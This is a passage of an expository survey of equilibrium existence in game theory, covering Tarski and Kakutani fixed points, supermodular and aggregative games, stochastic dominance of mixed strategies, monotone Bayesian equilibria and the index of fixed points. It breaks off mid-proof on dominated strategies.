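Suppose three players each choose 0 or 1. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A pure equilibrium would require three different choices, which is impossible with only two values.

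Reversing players' orders cannot make all three responses rise, because each reversal changes the direction of exactly two of them. If we reverse player 1's order, for example, player 1's response to player 2 and player 3's response to player 1 both change direction. Since we start with three falling responses, the number of falling responses is always odd. With four players in a cycle, reversing the order of every second player makes all four responses rise, and the profile (0, 1, 0, 1) is an equilibrium.

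If the three players can randomise, the only equilibrium is for each to choose 1 with probability ½. The next player is then equally likely to choose 0 or 1, so a player differs from the next with probability ½ whatever they choose. If player 1 chose 1 with probability above ½, player 3 would choose 0, player 2 would choose 1, and player 1 would choose 0, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out a probability below ½. If player 1's probability is exactly ½, player 2 must also use ½ to keep player 1 indifferent, and player 3 must use ½ to keep player 2 indifferent.

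An equilibrium can exist without randomising. Suppose that the players choose any number from 0 to 1, and each wants to choose 1 minus the next player's number. The responses are continuous, so Brouwer's theorem gives a pure equilibrium. It again has everyone at ½, which is in the convex interval from 0 to 1 but not in the two-point sets.

### Games that depend on a total

Decreasing responses are less of an obstacle to equilibrium in an aggregative game, where a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and a total of everyone's actions. In Cournot competition, for example, a firm's profit depends on how much its competitors produce altogether, but not on which of them produces it. The three-player cycle is not aggregative, because player 1's payoff depends on player 2's choice but not on player 3's.

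Novshek proved that a Cournot equilibrium exists for any number of firms if, for every total output Z at which the price is positive,

P′(Z) + ZP″(Z) ≤ 0.

The condition is that a firm's marginal revenue, the extra revenue from a little more output, does not rise when its competitors produce more. Any concave demand curve satisfies it. The firms can have different costs, including fixed costs, as long as costs do not fall with output and do not jump in a way that leaves a firm without a best response.

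Under this condition, best responses never rise, so all their jumps are downward, whereas McManus's theorem is about upward jumps. McManus allows any downward-sloping demand but requires identical firms with convex costs, while Novshek allows almost any costs but restricts demand. Novshek also showed that if this restriction fails at an output that a firm might optimally choose, there is a set of firms for which no equilibrium exists.

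In an equilibrium with total output Q, each firm's output q must be a best response to Q − q. Novshek starts with a total so large that no firm wants to produce, then lowers it and follows the outputs that satisfy this condition until they add up to the total. Such outputs can disappear suddenly as the total changes, and much of the proof deals with these cases. In *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, Nikolai Kukushkin doubts that Novshek's original argument is a proof, though he praises the beauty of its construction. He published a rigorous version in 1994 that also works when firms can produce only whole units.

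Kukushkin's later theorem explains why the three-player cycle has no equilibrium. The theorem requires each player i to respond to a weighted sum of the others' actions, Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ, with reciprocal weights (αᵢⱼ = αⱼᵢ). The cycle fails this condition because player 2's choice affects player 1 but player 1's does not affect player 2. One of Kukushkin's examples that meets it is a group of neighbouring car parks whose owners decide how much lighting to install. Each owner's lamps also light the other car parks, and the more light an owner gets from the neighbours, the less the owner installs. The weights are reciprocal because the effect of one car park on another depends on the distance between them.

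If the players choose only 0 or 1, a potential function shows why reciprocity is enough. Suppose player i prefers 1 if the weighted sum is below some threshold tᵢ, and 0 if it is above. Let

P(x) = Σᵢ tᵢxᵢ − Σ_{i<j} αᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

When player i switches from 0 to 1, P changes by tᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ, which is positive exactly when player i prefers 1. A profile that maximises P is therefore a pure equilibrium. If αᵢⱼ and αⱼᵢ differed, no single term in P could describe the effect on both players.

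Kukushkin proves the general result with a more complicated potential. In every finite game of this kind, players who switch to best responses one at a time reach an equilibrium after finitely many steps. The weights can be positive for some pairs of players and negative for others, so the theorem covers games in which some responses rise and others fall.

### Whose order is it?

Reversing firm 2's order changed only how we describe the duopoly. Some authors treat the order as part of the game, because prices and quantities have a natural one. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) treats it as a tool that the analyst may choose freely. He asks which games have an order on strategy profiles that makes the profiles a lattice and best responses monotone.

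Every game with at least two pure equilibria has such an order. One equilibrium lies below all other profiles, another lies above them all, and the rest are incomparable with each other. Any set of two or more profiles then has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, so the lattice is complete. If each player always has exactly one best response, the best-response map is monotone, because it fixes the top and bottom profiles, and two different profiles are comparable only if one of them is the top or the bottom. If players can have several best responses, a weaker form of monotonicity holds, in which for any two comparable profiles, some best response to the higher one is at least as high as some best response to the lower one.

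Tarski's theorem then gives back the two equilibria we used to build the order. It also places all other equilibria between them, but in this order every other profile lies between them too. In the duopoly without fixed costs, by contrast, we chose the order from the direction of the responses before we knew the equilibrium, and repeated best responses from the two ends led to that equilibrium.

In a finite game with unique best responses and exactly one pure equilibrium, a suitable order exists if and only if repeated best responses never return to a profile other than the equilibrium. If they never do, every profile leads to the equilibrium. We can then rank profiles by the number of steps this takes, with fewer steps ranking higher, and order tied profiles by the ranks of the profiles they lead to next. The best-response map preserves this order.

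Cycles also show that some games with continuous responses fail the conditions of Tarski's theorem under every order. When the three players choose numbers from 0 to 1, the best-response map swaps (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Suppose some order made the profiles a complete lattice and the map monotone. The map would send the least upper bound of these two profiles to a point at or above itself, so it would have a fixed point above both profiles. Similarly, it would have a fixed point below both. But the map has only one fixed point, which would have to be above and below both profiles. The two profiles would then be equal, which is a contradiction.

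Echenique calls his result negative because it implies that "the predictive power of complementarities alone is very weak". In *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos agree that complementarity has much predictive power only when combined with other structure. Echenique still defends the theory by comparing complementarity to compactness, which remains a powerful tool even though a suitable construction can also give it to most spaces.

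One source of additional structure is a prediction about how equilibria change. Suppose the order must make best responses monotone and also place the equilibrium e of a game below the equilibrium e′ that results from changing a parameter. Echenique gives an example in which no order does both. Before the change, the best-response map sends e′ to a third profile x. After the change, it sends x to e and e to e′. If e is below e′, monotonicity before the change implies that e is below x. Monotonicity after the change then implies that e′ is at or below e, which contradicts the assumption that e is below e′.

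## Mixed strategies and private information: combining order with topology

Randomising makes every strategy set convex, so Kakutani's theorem applies to mixed strategies in any finite game. Tarski's theorem needs an order on mixed strategies, usually first-order stochastic dominance. A set of actions is an upper set if, whenever it contains an action, it also contains every higher one. One mixed strategy dominates another if it gives at least as much probability to every upper set, or equivalently, if it gives every non-decreasing function of the action at least as high an expected value.

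When actions are numbers, we can order lotteries by comparing only their probabilities of choosing at least each number. With efforts 0, 1 and 2, let one lottery choose 1 for certain and another choose 0 or 2 with probability ½ each. The first chooses at least 1 with probability 1 and chooses 2 with probability 0, while the second has probability ½ for both. Neither lottery dominates the other. Their join takes the larger probability in each comparison, 1 and ½, so it chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability. Their meet takes the smaller probabilities, ½ and 0, so it chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

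*Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique, 2000) shows that the lotteries over any compact set of numbers form a complete lattice, and that if a supermodular game has one-dimensional strategies, the game with mixed strategies is also supermodular. By Zhou's theorem, all its equilibria, pure and mixed, then form a complete lattice.

### Two lotteries without a meet

Strategies with several parts behave differently, as Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien showed with an example in 1977. Suppose a firm chooses a low or high price and a small or large advertising budget, so its actions are the four pairs in {0,1} × {0,1}. The lottery x chooses (0,0) or (1,1) with probability ½ each, and x′ chooses (1,0) or (0,1) with the same probabilities. Two other lotteries lie below both: a, which chooses (0,0) or (1,0), and b, which chooses (0,0) or (0,1), again with probability ½ each.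 The table gives the probability of each upper set except the empty set and the whole set.

| Upper set | x | x′ | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {(1,1)} | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {(1,1), (1,0)} | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| {(1,1), (0,1)} | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| {(1,1), (1,0), (0,1)} | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

In every row, the entries for a and b are no larger than those for x and x′, so a and b are lower bounds. A greatest lower bound c would dominate both. It would put no probability on (1,1), because x′ puts none there. The second and third rows would then require c to put probability at least ½ on each of (1,0) and (0,1). Its entry in the last row would be 1, but that entry can be at most ½, the entry for x. So x and x′ have no meet. Their maximal lower bounds are a, b and every mixture of the two.

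Echenique points out that the same thing happens in any lattice of actions with two incomparable elements. Nash's existence proof still works, but Tarski's theorem no longer applies, and the strong set order is no longer defined because it relies on joins and meets.

### Pseudo lattices

In *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, Che, Kim and Kojima (2019, revised March 2026) work with minimal upper bounds and maximal lower bounds, of which there may be several. An upper bound is minimal if no other upper bound lies below it. In a pseudo lattice, every pair of elements has at least one minimal upper bound and at least one maximal lower bound. A pseudo lattice is complete if every subset has at least one of each and every chain (a subset in which any two elements are comparable) has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

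Their first example has six points: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (3,3). The set is not a lattice because (1,0) and (0,1) have two minimal upper bounds, (2,1) and (1,2), but it is a complete pseudo lattice.

Suppose a partially ordered set has a compact topology in which the points above any given point form a closed set, and so do the points below it. Then the set is a complete pseudo lattice exactly when it has a least and a greatest element. Compactness ensures that every nonempty chain has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. If the set has a least element, that element is a lower bound of any subset S. The least upper bound of a chain of lower bounds of S is also a lower bound of S, so S has a maximal lower bound by Zorn's lemma. If the set has a greatest element, the same argument in reverse gives a minimal upper bound. For the converse, a minimal upper bound of the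 whole set is its greatest element, and a maximal lower bound is its least.

The lotteries over {0,1} × {0,1} meet this condition. They form a compact set whose least element puts probability 1 on (0,0) and whose greatest element puts probability 1 on (1,1).

Every monotone function f from a complete pseudo lattice to itself has a fixed point. Tarski's proof used the least upper bound of all the points with x ≤ f(x), which may not exist here. Che and colleagues instead take a chain of such points that cannot be extended. Let c be its least upper bound. For every x in the chain, x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(c), so c ≤ f(c). Applying f again gives f(c) ≤ f(f(c)), so we could add f(c) to the chain. Since the chain cannot be extended, it must already contain f(c), so f(c) ≤ c and c is a fixed point.

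The fixed points again form a complete pseudo lattice, so there is a least and a greatest one. They need not form a lattice, since the identity on the six-point set fixes all six points.

For a set-valued map F, the theorem has two conditions. First, each F(x) must be nonempty, its chains must have least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds, and it must contain all the minimal upper bounds and maximal lower bounds of its nonempty subsets. Second, F must be monotone, meaning that if x′ ≥ x, y is in F(x) and y′ is in F(x′), then F(x′) contains every minimal upper bound of y and y′, and F(x) contains every maximal lower bound. On a lattice, this means that F is increasing in the strong set order.

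Older theorems require less of the set. Abian and Arthur Brown proved in 1961 that a monotone function f has a fixed point if every nonempty chain in the set has a least upper bound and some point satisfies x ≤ f(x). Smithson extended this result to set-valued maps in 1971. Apart from a condition on the limits of chains, his theorem requires only that if y is in F(x) and x′ ≥ x, then F(x′) contains some point at or above y.

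These theorems do not guarantee extremal fixed points. Consider a set of three points, 0, p and q, where 0 lies below both p and q, and p and q are incomparable. The identity on this set satisfies the conditions of both theorems but has no greatest fixed point. Che and colleagues assume more about the set because they want to compare the equilibria of different games, and they need the least and greatest equilibria to do so.

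### Mixed and perfect equilibria

The set-valued theorem does not apply directly to best responses in mixed strategies, because payoffs that are supermodular in actions do not always have the corresponding property for lotteries. Suppose the firm earns 2 from (0,0) or (1,0), 1 from (1,1) and nothing from (0,1). These payoffs are supermodular. The firm earns 1½ from the lottery x and 1 from b, so moving up from b to x is profitable. The property for lotteries would then require the corresponding move up from x′ to be profitable too. But one minimal upper bound of x and x′ puts equal probability on (0,1) and (1,1), and the firm earns only ½ from it, compared with 1 from x′.

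Che and colleagues therefore apply their theorem only to the greatest and least best responses. A lottery is a best response exactly when every action it assigns positive probability is a best response, so every best-response lottery lies between the player's least and greatest pure best responses. Both rise when the other players' lotteries rise. A supermodular game therefore has a least and a greatest equilibrium among all its pure and mixed equilibria, and both are pure. Milgrom and Roberts had proved this for continuous payoffs. Che and colleagues replace continuity with a weaker condition that ensures best responses exist.

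If the pure strategies form a complete lattice, Tarski's theorem is enough to prove this result. Let σ be a mixed equilibrium and let s be the profile of greatest pure best responses to it, so that σ ≤ s. The greatest best responses to s are at least as high as those to σ, so they are at or above s. By Tarski's proof, every profile with this property is at or below the greatest pure equilibrium. Since σ ≤ s, σ is also at or below that equilibrium. The theorem on pseudo lattices also covers cases where the pure strategies do not form a lattice, such as the six-point set.

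Che and colleagues also study perfect equilibria, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1975. Suppose every player must choose every action with at least some small probability, as if by mistake. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as this minimum probability shrinks to zero. For example, let two players each earn 1 if both choose "high" and 0 otherwise. Both choosing "low" is an equilibrium, but it is not perfect, because "high" is strictly better if the other player has any chance of choosing it.

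Every supermodular game has a perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, and all its maximal and minimal perfect equilibria are pure. It is not known whether a greatest and a least one always exist, because different patterns of mistakes may lead to incomparable limits. Che and colleagues write that their argument "would be impossible with standard methods", since the lotteries that include every action do not form a lattice. For ordinary supermodular games, however, another argument does use standard methods. In it, each player chooses an intended action, which a random mistake sometimes replaces. The expected payoffs are supermodular in the intended actions, so Tarski's theorem gives an equilibrium for each pattern of mistakes.

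If payoffs are discontinuous, a perfect equilibrium may not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and each earns 1 unless both choose 1, in which case both earn nothing. Every pair except (1, 1) is a perfect equilibrium. The pair (1, 1) is a limit of these, so it is also perfect, but either player would gain by choosing a lower number.

### Price competition with jumps

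In the pricing game between two firms, best responses exist if there are finitely many prices, but they may not rise with the rival's price. Suppose both firms have a unit cost of 2 and choose whole-number prices from 1 to 5. A single buyer buys one unit from the cheaper firm, and a coin toss decides ties.

| Rival's price | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3, 4 | 4 |

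When the rival charges 2, a firm cannot make a profit, so 5 is one of its best responses. When the rival charges 3, the only best response is 3. The greatest best response therefore falls when the rival raises its price from 2 to 3, but the least best response never falls as the rival's price rises.

Che and colleagues show that this is true of a broad class of pricing games with finitely many prices, in which demand may jump or drop to zero. They prove a version of their fixed-point theorem that uses only the lower-bound half of the monotonicity condition and guarantees that a least equilibrium exists. In the example, the equilibria are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). If the unit cost rises to 3, the least equilibrium rises to (3, 3).

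### Why mixed equilibria are unstable

In the effort game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses 0 and 2 with equal probability. This equilibrium lies between the pure equilibria (0, 0) and (2, 2) when strategies are ordered by stochastic dominance.

Suppose, however, that each player believes the partner will choose 2 with probability ½ + ε. The partner's expected effort is then 1 + 2ε. Effort 2 earns 2(1 + 2ε) − 2 = 4ε and effort 0 earns 0, so both players choose 2. After seeing this, neither has any reason to expect less effort than before, so they choose 2 again and never return to the mixture, however small ε is. If their beliefs start slightly below ½, both choose 0 and stay there for the same reason.

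Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove this for every supermodular game with strictly increasing differences and every equilibrium in which at least two players mix. They make two assumptions about how players learn:

- Players are myopic, so in each round they choose a best response to their current beliefs and do not try to influence later rounds.
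- Beliefs are weakly monotone. If the others keep choosing actions at least as high as any that a player had thought possible, that player's beliefs do not fall.

Players have weakly monotone beliefs if they expect others to repeat their actions from the last round. So do players in fictitious play, who expect others to keep choosing actions about as often as they have in the past. Bayesian updating also produces weakly monotone beliefs if stochastic dominance ranks all the strategies a player thinks the others might be using.

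The proof shifts each player's beliefs slightly towards the others' greatest best responses. Because payoffs have strictly increasing differences, every best response to the new beliefs is at least as high as the greatest best response to the old ones. Actions therefore change more than beliefs did, and the play that players then observe supports the shift in their beliefs.

For almost all payoffs in two-player games with two actions each, a mixed equilibrium is therefore either unstable or the only equilibrium, as in matching pennies. Echenique and Edlin report that Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps had already shown that players in their model learn the mixed equilibrium when it is the only one. Whether players learn it depends on how they adjust, since Nash's gain map moves them away from the equilibrium of matching pennies.

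*Strategic complementarity in games* cites the instability result as a reason to study only pure equilibria. Pure equilibria can be unstable too. *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* shows that a locally stable equilibrium exists under very general conditions, but also gives examples of games with strategic complements that have none.

### Small private differences

One defence of mixed equilibria is that people respond to small differences in their payoffs that others cannot see, rather than randomising. John Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, every mixed equilibrium is a limit of pure equilibria of games with such differences.

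Suppose each player in the effort game privately observes a number θ, drawn independently and uniformly from −h to h, and earns an extra θa from effort a. The payoff is still convex in a player's own effort, so moderate effort is never best. If the partner's expected effort is b, effort 2 earns 2(b − 1 + θ) and effort 0 earns nothing, so the player chooses 2 when θ is above 1 − b.

If the partner chooses 2 when their own θ is above a cutoff c, then b = 1 − c/h. The player's best cutoff is therefore c/h, or the nearest end of the interval [−h, h] if c/h lies outside it. The cutoff 0 is always a fixed point. At this cutoff, each player chooses 2 half of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but strictly prefers the chosen effort unless θ is 0.

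Whether this equilibrium is stable depends on h. If h is ½, a cutoff of −0.1 leads to −0.2, then −0.4, then −0.5, where both players always choose 2. If h is 2, the same cutoff leads to −0.05, then −0.025, and the cutoff returns to 0. Echenique and Edlin prove more generally that, for any given error in beliefs, the pure version of a mixed equilibrium is unstable if the private differences are small enough. They contrast this with Vincent Crawford's result that mixed equilibria are unstable in all finite games under another kind of adjustment. Crawford's result relies on players being exactly indifferent, so it fails once they have private differences.

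Private information also lets us apply Brouwer's theorem, because a player's best cutoff is a continuous function of the partner's cutoff, even though the best effort jumps from 0 to 2 as the partner's expected effort passes 1.

### Monotone strategies as lists of cutoffs

In a Bayesian game, a player's private information is called the player's type, and a pure strategy maps types to actions. The strategy is monotone if higher types never choose lower actions. In an auction, for example, the type may be how much a bidder values a painting, and the action is a bid.

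In the effort game, each player wants to work harder if the partner does. Auctions lack this property. In the auction for a painting, the winner pays their own bid, and we assume that bids are whole numbers. One bidder values the painting at 10, and the opponent is equally likely to bid 0 or h. The best bid is 3 if h is 2, and 4 if h is 3. But if h is 6, the best bid is 1, because beating the higher bid is no longer worth the price. The best bid rises and then falls as h increases, so reversing one player's order does not make the best responses monotone.

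Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, uses a different kind of monotonicity, which concerns how a player's choice varies with the player's own type. Her single crossing condition requires that, whenever all the other players use monotone strategies, a player's expected payoff has the single-crossing property in that player's own action and type. This means that if a low type prefers a higher action to a lower one, all higher types do too. Each player therefore has a monotone best response to monotone strategies.

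With finitely many actions, a monotone strategy is a step function, which we can describe by the types at which it steps up. Suppose types range from 0 to 1 and the actions are 0, 1 and 2. A monotone strategy is then a pair of cutoffs x₁ ≤ x₂. Types below x₁ choose 0, types between the cutoffs choose 1, and types above x₂ choose 2. The possible pairs form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), at which all types choose 0, 1 and 2 respectively. This triangle is compact and convex even though the set of actions is not convex.

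To apply Kakutani's theorem, Athey has to show that the set of optimal cutoff vectors is convex. Suppose there are two actions, and cutoffs x and y are both optimal, with x below y. Types between them choose the high action under x and the low action under y, so they must be indifferent, and every cutoff between x and y is also optimal. With more actions, the proof relies on the strong set order. Suppose an average of two optimal vectors assigns action m to type t. If a higher action k is optimal for t, and m is optimal for some higher type, then m, the lower of the two actions, must also be optimal for t.

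If no single type has positive probability, a small change in a cutoff has only a small effect on payoffs, so the graph of the best-response map is closed. Kakutani's theorem then implies that every game with finitely many actions that satisfies the single crossing condition has an equilibrium in monotone pure strategies.

Athey approximates a continuum of actions with finer and finer finite sets. The equilibrium strategies for these sets are bounded monotone functions, and any sequence of such functions has a subsequence that converges to a monotone function. If payoffs are continuous, the limit is an equilibrium. First-price auctions, like the one above, need another argument because payoffs jump at ties. Earlier proofs started from a mixed equilibrium and turned it into a pure one, which required players' types to be independent, at least conditional on some common factor. Athey replaces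 independence with the single crossing condition, but her types and actions are still one-dimensional.

Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, handle auctions in which single crossing can fail. They show that it fails only when winning bids tie or when someone makes a bid that no rational bidder would make. They avoid ties by giving bidders different sets of possible bids, then take limits as these sets become finer.

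### Several dimensions and contractible sets

In 2003, David McAdams extended Athey's result to types and actions with several dimensions, as in auctions where bidders want more than one unit. In several dimensions, the boundary between types that choose different actions can be a curve or a surface, which finitely many cutoffs cannot describe. McAdams therefore used Glicksberg's theorem instead of Kakutani's. He still had to prove that the sets of monotone best responses are convex, which required further assumptions about the order on types, their distribution and the sets of actions.

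Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, shows that convexity is unnecessary by using the theorem of Eilenberg and Montgomery, which requires only that the sets of best responses be contractible. A strategy is a best response exactly when it gives almost every type an optimal action, so a strategy that follows one best response for some types and another for the rest is also a best response.

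Suppose types are uniform on [0,1], s is a monotone best response and s̄ is the greatest one. For each r from 0 to 1, let types up to 1 − r follow s and higher types follow s̄. The combined strategy is a best response, and it is monotone because s̄ is never below s. As r rises from 0 to 1, the strategy changes continuously from s to s̄, if we measure the distance between two strategies by the average difference between their actions. The set of monotone best responses can therefore be shrunk continuously to s̄, with every intermediate strategy still in the set.

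This argument can fill the gap in a set of best responses like {0,2}. If a player has a continuum of types that are all indifferent between 0 and 2, the player can move gradually from 0 to 2 as a growing share of types chooses 2.

Reny's theorem does not require Euclidean types or actions, and single crossing is useful only to ensure that monotone best responses exist. Any two actions must have a join, and the join of two optimal actions must be optimal, but two actions do not need a meet. We may also choose the order on types, which matters for an auction of several units in which all winners pay the same price. McAdams gave an example with risk-averse bidders that has no monotone pure equilibrium when we order types coordinate by coordinate. Reny uses a different order and proves that such auctions have an equilibrium monotone in that order.

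Like Athey, Reny requires that no single type have positive probability. Otherwise, changing the action of a single type would make the strategy jump. *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Van Zandt and Vives, 2007) does not need this condition, because it uses order instead of continuous deformation. Its result covers discrete and continuous types, as well as multidimensional types and actions. It applies to games with strategic complementarities in which the gain from a higher action does not fall as anyone's type rises, and in which a player with a higher type expects the others to have higher types, in the sense of stochastic dominance.

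A player with a higher type then has more reason to choose a high action and also expects higher actions from others who use monotone strategies. Best responses to monotone strategies are therefore monotone in type. If all types start with the highest action and players repeatedly switch to their greatest best responses, their strategies stay monotone and move down to the greatest equilibrium. Starting from the lowest action gives the least equilibrium in the same way. According to Reny, this is "perhaps the strongest possible" existence result for Bayesian games with strategic complementarities. It does not cover the auction in which the best bid falls from 4 to 1, because a bidder there may respond to higher bids by bidding less.

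## What each theorem says about the set of equilibria

A game may have several equilibria, and a proof that one exists may give no information about the others. Under Brouwer's conditions, any nonempty closed subset of the domain can be the set of fixed points of a continuous function. Tarski's theorem guarantees that a monotone map on a complete lattice has a least and a greatest fixed point. In a game, every equilibrium lies between these two, and they often show which equilibria each player prefers and how equilibria move when payoffs change.

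### Which sets can be sets of fixed points

Let K be a compact convex set with more than one point, and let F be any nonempty closed subset of K. Choose a point p in F. Write D for the largest distance between two points of K and d(x, F) for the distance from x to the nearest point of F. The function

f(x) = x + (d(x, F)/D)(p − x)

moves x a fraction d(x, F)/D of the way to p. Since p is in F, x is at least as far from p as it is from F, so the fraction is between 0 and 1. The new point therefore lies on the segment from x to p, which is in K because K is convex. The function is continuous because d(x, F) is. Points of F do not move, since their distance from F is zero. Every other point is a positive distance from F, because F is closed, so it moves. The fixed points of f are therefore exactly the points of F.

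*Fixed Point Sets* (Ward, 1973) uses this construction and credits H. Robbins with the case of a ball. The fixed point set F could be two points, a circle or infinitely many separate pieces. Games with continuous payoffs that are concave in a player's own strategy allow the same variety. If player 1 wants to choose f(a₂) and player 2 wants to copy player 1, the equilibria are the pairs (x, x) with x in F. Finite games allow less variety because their mixed equilibria are the solutions of finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, so they form finitely many connected pieces.

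By Tarski's theorem, the fixed points of a monotone map on a complete lattice L form a nonempty complete lattice in the order inherited from L. Conversely, every nonempty subset E of L that is a complete lattice in this order is the set of fixed points of some monotone map on L. One such map sends each x in L to the least upper bound, within E, of the elements of E at or below x. It is monotone because raising x can only add to these elements. It fixes every element of E and takes values only in E, so its fixed points are exactly the elements of E.

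A closed set need not be a complete lattice, and a complete lattice need not be closed. In the square [0,1] × [0,1], the set {(0, 1), (1, 0)} is closed, so some continuous function has exactly these two fixed points. No monotone map does, because neither point is below the other, so the set has no least element. On the interval [0,1], the set [0,½) ∪ {1} is a complete lattice but is not closed. It is the set of fixed points of the monotone map that fixes every x below ½ and sends all other points to 1.

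### Counting with the index

Topology gives more information if we rule out functions whose graphs touch the diagonal without crossing it. Yildiz describes a model by Peter Diamond in which many people search for trading partners. Each person chooses an effort a from 0 to 1 and receives the payoff θa·g(ā) − a²/2, where ā is the average effort of the others and θ is the value of a match. The best response is θg(ā). Suppose g(ā) = 3ā² − 2ā³, which is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. If θ = 1, there are three equilibria, in which everyone chooses 0, everyone chooses ½, or everyone chooses 1.

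The index of a fixed point x of a smooth function f on an interval is the sign of 1 − f′(x). It is +1 if the graph is less steep than the diagonal at x, and −1 if it is steeper. In the search model, the slopes at 0, ½ and 1 are 0, 3/2 and 0, so the indices are +1, −1 and +1. In several dimensions, the index is the sign of the determinant of I − Df(x), where I is the identity matrix and Df(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives. McLennan (2016) explains in *The Index +1 Principle* that the indices add up to +1 if this determinant is not zero at any fixed point. If k fixed points have index −1, then k + 1 have index +1, so the total, 2k + 1, is odd.

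The number can be even if the graph touches the diagonal without crossing it. Take F = {¼, ¾} and p = ¼ in the construction above. Points on both sides of ¾ move down, so the graph touches the diagonal at ¾ from below. This fixed point has index 0. It disappears if we lower the function slightly, and splits into two fixed points, with indices −1 and +1, if we raise the function slightly.

Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost every finite game has a finite, odd number of equilibria, counting mixed ones. "Almost every" means that, for games of any given size, the exceptions form a closed set of measure zero in the space of payoffs. Harsanyi gave a new proof in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points* (1973).

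Harsanyi changes the payoffs gradually. For each s from 0 to 1, a player's new payoff is 1 − s times the expected payoff in the original game, plus s times the sum of the logarithms of the player's own probabilities. At s = 1 only the logarithms matter, so in the unique equilibrium every player chooses all actions with equal probability. For any positive s, a player who gave an action zero probability would have a payoff of minus infinity, so every action has positive probability in every equilibrium. The equilibria for all values of s together form curves, which can end only at s = 1 or s = 0. One curve leads from the equilibrium at s = 1 to an equilibrium of the original game. Other curves join the remaining equilibria of the original game in pairs, much like the fully labelled triangles in the proof of Sperner's lemma.

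Take the effort game with payoffs ab − 2a + a²/2, and let the players choose only 0 or 2. At every equilibrium of the changed game, both players choose 2 with the same probability p, which satisfies

(2p − 1)(2(1 − s)p(1 − p) − s) = 0.

One solution is p = ½ for every s, and this curve leads to the mixed equilibrium. When s is below ⅓, there are two more solutions, which approach the pure equilibria p = 0 and p = 1 as s falls to zero. They form a single curve that starts at one pure equilibrium, turns back at s = ⅓ and ends at the other. The game has three equilibria, but the theorem does not apply to pure equilibria alone, since this game has two of them and matching pennies has none.

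### Small changes in payoffs

In a finite game, limits of equilibria are equilibria even if the payoffs change along the sequence. As with the closed graph in Nash's proof, this is because the inequalities that define an equilibrium also hold in the limit. So after a small change in payoffs, every equilibrium of the new game is close to some equilibrium of the old one.

The converse fails, because a small change can remove an equilibrium. In the earlier game, two players each earn 1 if both choose "high" and 0 otherwise. The only equilibria are both choosing "high" and both choosing "low", so this is one of the exceptional games with an even number of equilibria. Both choosing "low" has index 0. If each player earns a small bonus for choosing "high", both choosing "low" is no longer an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is close to it. If the bonus is for choosing "low" instead, a mixed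 equilibrium appears close to both choosing "low".

An equilibrium with a nonzero index always survives small changes in payoffs, in the sense that the new game has an equilibrium nearby. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, discusses a three-player game by E. Solan and O. N. Solan in which the index is hard to find by the usual methods. Each player has two actions and chooses the first with probability ½ + xᵢ. The players are indifferent when

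x₂ − x₃ + x₂x₃ = 0, x₃ − x₁ + x₃x₁ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂ = 0.

All three equations hold when every xᵢ is zero, but the determinant is also zero there, so its sign does not give the index. We can find it by solving the first two equations, which give x₃ = x₂/(1 − x₂) and x₁ = x₂/(1 − 2x₂). The left side of the third equation then becomes

3x₂²/(1 − 2x₂),

which is never negative near zero. A small bonus to player 3 for the first action therefore makes that action strictly better at every nearby solution of the first two equations. The equilibrium disappears, so its index is 0.

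An isolated fixed point of a continuous function in two or more dimensions can have any integer as its index. Pahl proves that, in finite three-player games, the same is true of isolated equilibria in which every player uses every action. In two-player games, such equilibria can only have index +1 or −1. If a set of equilibria has index 0, a small change in the map whose fixed points are the equilibria can always remove it. A small change in payoffs sometimes cannot, because changing the payoffs produces only some of the possible changes to the map. Pahl finds a class of isolated equilibria that survive all small changes in payoffs exactly when they survive all small changes in the map.

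The index also helps determine which equilibria are stable. Stefano Demichelis and Klaus Ritzberger proved in 2003 that an isolated equilibrium with index −1 is unstable under every adjustment process in which players come to rest exactly at the Nash equilibria and never move in a direction that lowers their payoff. Demichelis and Germano show that essentially all adjustment processes give an equilibrium the same index. McLennan argues that economists should therefore not expect to observe equilibria with index −1, though he allows for exceptions. In the effort game, the two pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. But an index of +1 does not guarantee stability. The only equilibrium of matching pennies has index +1, yet Nash's gain map moves players away from it.

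### Bounds on play

In a supermodular game, the least and greatest equilibria bound all the other equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts proved that they also bound the strategies that survive repeated removal of strongly dominated strategies: each surviving strategy lies between that player's strategies in the least and greatest equilibria. One strategy strongly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. The removal is repeated because removing some strategies can make others dominated.

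Suppose strategies are single numbers. Let s̄ be the highest profile of the others' strategies, let b̄ be the player's greatest best response to it, and let z be above b̄. By increasing differences, for every profile s of the others,

u(z, s) − u(b̄, s) ≤ u(z, s̄) − u(b̄, s̄) < 0.

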